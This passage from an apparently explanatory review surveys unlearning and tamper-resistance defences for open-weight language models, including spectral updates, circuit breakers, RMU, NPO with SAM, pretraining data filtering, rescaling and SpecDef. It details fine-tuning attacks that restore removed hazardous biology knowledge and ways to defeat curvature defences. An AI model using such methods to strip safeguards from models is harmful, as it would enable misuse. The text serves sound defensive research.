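The result reversed on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Adding noise to an existing unlearning method, ESD, lowered the share of nude pictures from 41% to 22%. But the convergence delay fell from 538 to 524, and to 517 when gradient ascent was added too, so the models relearned the unwanted content slightly faster. Tran and Woo suspect the optimiser is the cause, because they ran the relearning with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and so does not fit their analysis. Attackers who fine-tune language models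 normally use Adam or a close relative. The measure could be useful for language models, but there is little reason yet to expect that the method will be.

### Changing how each step moves a weight matrix

The choice of optimiser matters to the defender as well. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the unlearning loss and replaces only the rule for turning its gradient into a weight change.

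AdamW, the usual optimiser, scales each weight's step separately. In simplified form, it keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. A spectral update instead treats the weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient G into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength, and gives every pair the same strength:

$$G=U\Sigma V^{\top}\quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W=-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

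U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains the strengths that the update discards. Consider the gradient

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

For example, a gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has a strength of 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). Keeping only the signs of its entries gives a matrix of four ones, which has a strength of 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The spectral update gives the identity matrix, which has a strength of 1 along both. An optimiser that works entry by entry can therefore ignore a weaker direction in the gradient, while the spectral update changes the weights equally along both directions. If fine-tuning restores strong, widely shared directions first, a more evenly spread edit might last longer.

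An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Choi and colleagues use approximations. SOAP, an existing optimiser that tracks how the gradient's rows and columns vary together, worked best. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP biology score after NPO from 51.2% to 40.9%, while MMLU rose from 54.2% to 55.8%. The biology score after RMU fell less, from 30.8% under AdamW to 30.3% under SOAP.

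To test relearning, Choi and colleagues unlearned a tenth of TOFU and then fine-tuned on a random tenth of the forgotten material. For gradient difference, NPO and RMU, the spectral version was less able to reproduce the forgotten answers afterwards than the AdamW version. With the spectral version, RMU rebounded less sharply, and NPO stayed close to a model that had never been trained on the forgotten material. They suggest that RMU improved because the spectral version pushed the forget-set representations further from their old positions than AdamW did, while moving those of retained text about as little.

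They did not report a relearning attack on the hazardous-knowledge models. Facts about TOFU's fictional authors, like Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. The slower rebound is encouraging for RMU, but it may not carry over to knowledge of biology or cybersecurity.

### Representation-level and weight-space methods compared

The table sets the two groups side by side. The results for rerouting and RMU come from Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and the attack figures for both methods combine the tests by Zou and colleagues and by Che and colleagues:

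| Method | What training constrains | Computation | Effect on other abilities | Prompt attacks | Fine-tuning and other tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | Activations on harmful text | 150 steps | Average of six tests down 0.5 points | 3.8% of harmful requests succeeded | Up to 40 of 44 lost WMDP points returned |
| RMU | Activations at one layer | About 150 steps | MMLU down 1 point | Up to 8 of 44 lost points returned | Up to 31 of 44 lost points returned |
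| Distance regularisation | Distance from the original weights | 100 passes over the retain set | Lower test accuracy | No prompts to test, as the models classify images | Much better than circuit breakers on images |
| NPO with SAM | Forget loss under small weight changes | One extra gradient per step | MMLU down 16 points | No loss under an improved GCG | 4 points returned after 20 examples, 29 after 60 |
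| UNDO | Outputs, from partly random weights | 60–80% of retraining | Training aims for 95% of the teacher's performance | No comparable result | Matched filtered data in small-scale tests |
| RMU with spectral updates | Activations, with evenly spread weight changes | Extra matrix work at each step | MMLU about 1 point above ordinary RMU | No comparable result | Slower rebound on TOFU |

The rows come from different models and attacks, so only a few can be compared directly. None of these papers tests rerouting, distance regularisation, SAM and distillation together on one language model.

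The closest comparison for circuit breakers was made on image classifiers, using the same forget set, number of training passes and attack for every method. Distance regularisation clearly resisted fine-tuning better, though it had lower test accuracy. This is good evidence about the effect of moving the weights, but the circuit breaker was adapted from a method designed for text, and a classifier has no equivalent of refusing a request.

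The test that included both RMU and NPO with SAM used Zephyr-7B. After three passes over 20 examples, plain RMU had returned to 64% on WMDP's biology questions and NPO with SAM to 41%. But before the attack, the RMU model had scored 57% on MMLU and the NPO with SAM model 42%. A developer who chose NPO with SAM over plain RMU would give up 15 points of general knowledge for 23 points of protection against a very small attack.

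When Sondej and colleagues held the disturbance to other text equal, neither RMU nor NPO with SAM gave much protection against fine-tuning. In their test of written answers, RMU's word overlap after fine-tuning was 27.9%, almost the same as with no unlearning. They did not run that test on NPO with SAM, but its answer probability was only slightly below the original model's, which suggests a similar result.

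Representation-level methods have stronger evidence of robustness to adversarial prompts than SAM does. Zou and colleagues tested rerouting in ten settings, whereas the results for SAM come from one type of automated prompt search. Under that search, NPO with SAM kept all of its unlearning, while plain NPO lost much of it. Fan and colleagues found that plain NPO had barely changed the model's predictions for the first few words of an answer, and that SAM changed them much more. Plain NPO's weakness resembles the vulnerability of refusal training to prefilled answers.

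The choice also depends on who will hold the weights. If a model stays on the developer's servers and customers cannot fine-tune it, a few minutes of training with rerouting gives strong protection against most prompts. A published model needs resistance to fine-tuning, and the weight-space methods that take little compute have so far only delayed fine-tuning's effects. Distance regularisation and distillation have given more durable results, but they retrain much of the network, and researchers have shown these results only on image classifiers and small-scale language and arithmetic tasks.

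A developer can also combine methods from the two groups, because a loss on activations does not determine how the optimiser moves the weights. The gains so far vary widely. Distance regularisation substantially strengthened a circuit-broken image classifier, but adding SAM to RMU lowered the score after fine-tuning on 60 examples by only four points, from 64% to 60%.

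## Knowledge left out of training, and whether its absence guarantees resistance

Every defence described so far starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave that material out instead. Lee and colleagues used small models trained this way as the standard for judging distillation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered text and found that they withstood far more fine-tuning than models with circuit breakers. But a later paper led by Domenic Rosati, who also led the work on representation noising, proves that the absence of information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

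### Filtering the training text

The filter had up to two stages. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from WMDP's biology forget set and build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The first stage flagged every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

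The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged. The weak filter used the classifier only in the last phase of training, which had more scientific text. It removed 5.0% of that phase's documents, while the strong filter removed 9.4%. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents on hazardous subjects, but only 44% to 58% of all the documents it flagged were on such subjects. The strong filter therefore discarded a good deal of harmless biology text.

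Training each model on 550 billion tokens took about five days on 128 data-centre GPUs. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the total. Filtering therefore takes little extra compute for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but applying it to an existing model means repeating the pretraining.

### Questions that need no biology

Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with about 25% if length were unrelated to correctness. Longer correct answers are a common flaw in multiple-choice tests, since a true statement often needs qualifications that a false one doesn't. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options.

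O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions of the test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they computed the probability of each answer separately, so the options never appeared together, then adjusted for length and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They removed questions with options such as "all of the above", which don't work in this format, leaving 1,076.

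The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | All questions | 405 answerable from the options | Other 868 | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

When the answers were scored separately, both filtered models were at chance, within the range of about 22.4% to 27.6% that guessing usually gives on 1,076 questions. But the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% in this format, so filtering could lower the score by only about 11 points before it reached chance. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the filtered models remained clearly above chance.

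The filter might also have lowered the scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 further multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, using the rerouting method at six layers, and made a second version with latent adversarial training as well. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breakers and filtering were about equally effective. Circuit breakers did better on multiple-choice questions and when the prompt included 16 worked examples, while filtering did better when the answers were scored separately and, on average, against an automated prompt search.

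The difference was much larger under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps, or two passes through the WMDP biology forget set, totalling 305 million tokens. They ran the attack twice with LoRA and twice on all the weights. The filtered models resisted it throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier defences. They were slow to learn the answers to the test questions even though the forget set includes the papers behind those questions.

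The researchers then repeated the attack with Wikipedia text. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is the clearest practical advantage of filtering over circuit breakers, because a customer who fine-tunes a filtered model for an ordinary purpose is unlikely to bring back hazardous knowledge by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two GPUs, is not much. They think good training data may be harder to obtain than computation, and point to the cost of producing WMDP. But that cost includes paying experts to write questions, and the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public database. Text on how to build an actual weapon would be harder to find than these papers, which are relatively harmless substitutes for it.

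The test favoured the filter because the blocklist, the benchmark and the attack all drew on the same collection of papers. A developer filtering for a real danger can't know so precisely which facts an attacker will want. The models were also weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data.

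### Text supplied in the prompt

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but the model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget set. They asked each question once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

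The models with circuit breakers answered poorly even when the abstract contained the answer. Rerouting changes how a model represents hazardous text, whether the model is writing it or reading it in a prompt. Filtering doesn't train a model to do this. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for much of the knowledge that filtering removed, while a working circuit breaker would interfere with its use of the search results.

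Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on its activations, with little change on the other tests. But no model resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the relevant text. Fine-tuning can disable the circuit breaker, and the supplied text replaces the knowledge that filtering left out.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. It could add more for a novice who needs the paper explained. The ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only.

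### Facts, skills and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against general harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025), one trained on ordinary text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breakers did help these models.

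O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. A model can learn a tendency from a few examples because expressing it requires no new facts. The evidence on tendencies comes from two small models, so this is still a hypothesis.

Skills such as hacking may fall somewhere in between. Hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which developers have good reason to keep, so removing text about cyberattacks from the training data might still leave a model with much of the skill that hacking requires.

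### No information, and recovery in one step

Deeb and Roger defined knowledge as removed when the weights carry no information about it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that a model with no information about a subject doesn't necessarily take long to learn it.

They define recovery time as the number of training steps an attack needs to bring its loss down to a chosen level ε:

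$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;A)=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}$$

Here θ is the released weights, A is the attack (including its optimiser and step size), and L(θ_t) is the attacker's loss after t steps. The average is over the random choices in the attack. A guarantee based on information would give one minimum recovery time for all models with the same amount of information in their weights.

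A model with one weight is enough to rule out a useful guarantee of this kind. Its input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. At release a is 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is

$$L(a)=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

The slope of this loss at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1 and the model answers perfectly. A model with no information can therefore recover in one step, so the absence of information alone does not guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

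The model recovers so quickly because its input already contains the answer in a usable form. Similarly, if a large model trained on filtered data has learned general virology, it may need only a few examples to learn the part that the filter removed.

Changing the example's output to abX gives the opposite result. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) then both give an output of 0 for every input. From (0, 1), one step of size 1 reaches (1, 1), where the loss is zero. From (0, 0), the gradient is zero for both weights, so plain gradient descent never moves. Two models can therefore contain equally little information about the answer and still differ in whether gradient descent recovers it.

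A model can also keep all the information about an example but become slower to recover it. Suppose a model consists of a single number that starts at 0, and one harmful example moves it to +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the answer. Ten later steps on safe examples each shrink the number by 10%, leaving it at about +0.035 or −0.035. The sign still determines the answer, but the attacker now starts with a higher loss, 0.466 instead of 0.405.

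In all these examples, the attacker's data contain the right answers, so recovery time measures how quickly the model learns something the attacker already has. Leaving knowledge out of training does guarantee resistance when the attacker lacks the answers too. Fine-tuning computes the new weights from the released weights and the attacker's text, so if neither contains any information about a set of facts, the new weights cannot contain any either. This is consistent with the finding that Wikipedia text restored nothing in the filtered models. However, real filters miss some documents, and a model may infer some of the missing facts from other facts.

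### Rescaling without changing the output

The argument about speed also applies to large models, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, a model with weights (a, b) might output abx for an input x. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) all have a product of 1, so all three models output x, and no test of their answers could tell them apart.

Fine-tuning can. Suppose x is 1, the attacker wants an output of 2, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. A plain gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other one. From (2, 0.5), a rises by 0.05 to 2.05 and b rises by 0.2 to 0.7, so the output becomes 1.435. Adam, the optimiser most attackers use, instead starts by moving every weight by about the same amount, here 0.1. The table gives the output after one step of each kind:

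| a | b | Output at release | After a plain gradient step | After an Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.62 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 7.41 | 1.82 |

Rescaling leaves the released model's behaviour exactly the same, but it changes how well an attack using plain gradient descent works. Moderate rescaling speeds up the attack. Stronger rescaling makes it overshoot and can make it fail. From (8, 0.125), the first step ends further from the target than it began. Rescaling has a much smaller effect on the first Adam step.

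The attention layers of language models contain products of this kind. A layer computes a query for one token and a key for another, then multiplies them to determine which earlier tokens to draw on. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves every product unchanged. This rescaling takes one pass over those weights and needs no data or training.

Rescaling also leaves the amount of information in the weights unchanged, so any guarantee based on that information must hold for the rescaled version that recovers fastest. In a small test, Rosati and colleagues made a tiny language model unlearn two categories of news. In their only run of this comparison, the model relearned the categories in 280 steps without rescaling and in 25 steps after rescaling by 32. A similar model that had never been trained on them needed 75 steps on average, so a model that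 has never learned something isn't necessarily slow to learn it.

### Rescaling the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues then tested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained all the weights on 1,173 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and tested the models on the other 100. Each attack was a single pass of 293 plain gradient steps, repeated with three random orderings of the questions. The accuracies are averages in per cent:

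| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled by 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled by 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model scored 69.3% on the training questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, even though it had seen all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", the particular set of weights that happened to represent the model.

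The experiment supports the narrower claim that the ranking of two models in a given attack can depend on how their weights are scaled. By their own argument, a fair test compares the fastest version of each model. But they rescaled the filtered model to make it faster and tried the unfiltered model only as released and in a slower form. If rescaling can also speed up the unfiltered model, the gap could reopen.

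The match is also closer on the training questions than on the held-out ones. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so rescaling closed slightly more than half of the original gap. With only 100 held-out questions, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about ten points, and repeating the run with the training questions in a different order does not reduce it.

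These scores also don't measure how much biology the models learned. The test used the full benchmark, including questions a model can answer from the options alone. The filtered model's 45.3% is about what it would score by always picking the longest answer, and the rescaled model's 54.0% is close to the best score among models that were shown the options without the questions. Training on questions from the same benchmark teaches such shortcuts effectively. O'Brien and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem when they trained filtered models on biology papers rewritten to contain false information. The models' scores often rose, and the researchers suspect this was because the models got better at guessing.

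The new attack was also much smaller, using 1,172 short questions where the original used about 160,000 long passages. A short attack that succeeds would normally matter more than a long one that fails, but the results don't show that the new attack restored the same knowledge. A better test would rescale both models, choose the best step size for each, use Adam as well as plain gradient descent, and measure the results on the corrected questions.

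These weaknesses concern the experiment and do not affect the proof. The one-weight model is enough to show that missing information does not guarantee slow recovery. Filtering probably still slows recovery in practice, but developers have to measure how much for each model and attack.

### Slowing an attack through curvature

In a companion paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the same group (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on WMDP's biology questions with AdamW and counted the steps needed to pass 60% on held-out questions. At the highest of five learning rates, the strongly filtered model took 126 steps, a rerouted Llama-3 model took 23, and an undefended Llama model took 10. At the next highest rate, the rerouted model again took 23 steps, while the filtered model had not reached 60% after 510 steps. The filtered and rerouted models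 have different base models, so the ratio of their step counts is only a rough guide to how much better filtering resists fine-tuning.

The filtered model's resistance again depended on the attack settings. It had resisted 510 steps at one learning rate, but at the same rate it passed 60% in about 200 steps when Rosati, Zeng and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten batches of 16 questions. They suspect that filtering leaves the model with noisy gradients on hazardous questions, which averaging would make more reliable. However, if each step was one weight update, the successful attack also processed about ten times as many examples as the failed one.

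The paper mainly studies SpecDef, a defence that uses rescaling deliberately. SpecDef multiplies the strongest directions of some weight matrices by a large factor and adds extra layers that cancel the change. The model's output stays the same, but its loss curves much more sharply as the weights change. An attacker's usual step size then overshoots, as it did from (8, 0.125), and a step small enough to avoid overshooting may not effectively change the weights.

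With a factor of 10,000, SpecDef barely changed a Llama model's benchmark scores, but fine-tuning the defended model on hazardous questions ruined it at every learning rate tested. The defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it is unsuitable for a model that customers are meant to adapt. A later paper by the group, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), studies guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about the attack.

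Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo this kind of defence by spreading the large factor over several layers, so that no single layer is difficult to train. For example, adding two layers lets the attacker split a factor of one million into three factors of 100. In a test with one defended layer, fine-tuning failed with one added layer but succeeded in 100 steps with two. In a small model with every layer defended, undoing a factor of 100,000 made the model about four times as large. The required increase in size grows only slowly with the strength of the defence. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also argue that, under common assumptions about neural networks, any defence that works by raising curvature without limit is vulnerable to the same attack.

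So neither low information nor high curvature at release guarantees resistance to an informed attacker. A guarantee of slow recovery would have to limit how far any permitted training step can lower the attacker's loss, at the released weights and at every point the attack might reach from there. That limit would also have to hold for every rescaling, optimiser and step size available to the attacker. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues suggest starting with how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and whether they move towards the attacker's goal. But fine-tuning changes this response, so measuring it once before release would not be enough.
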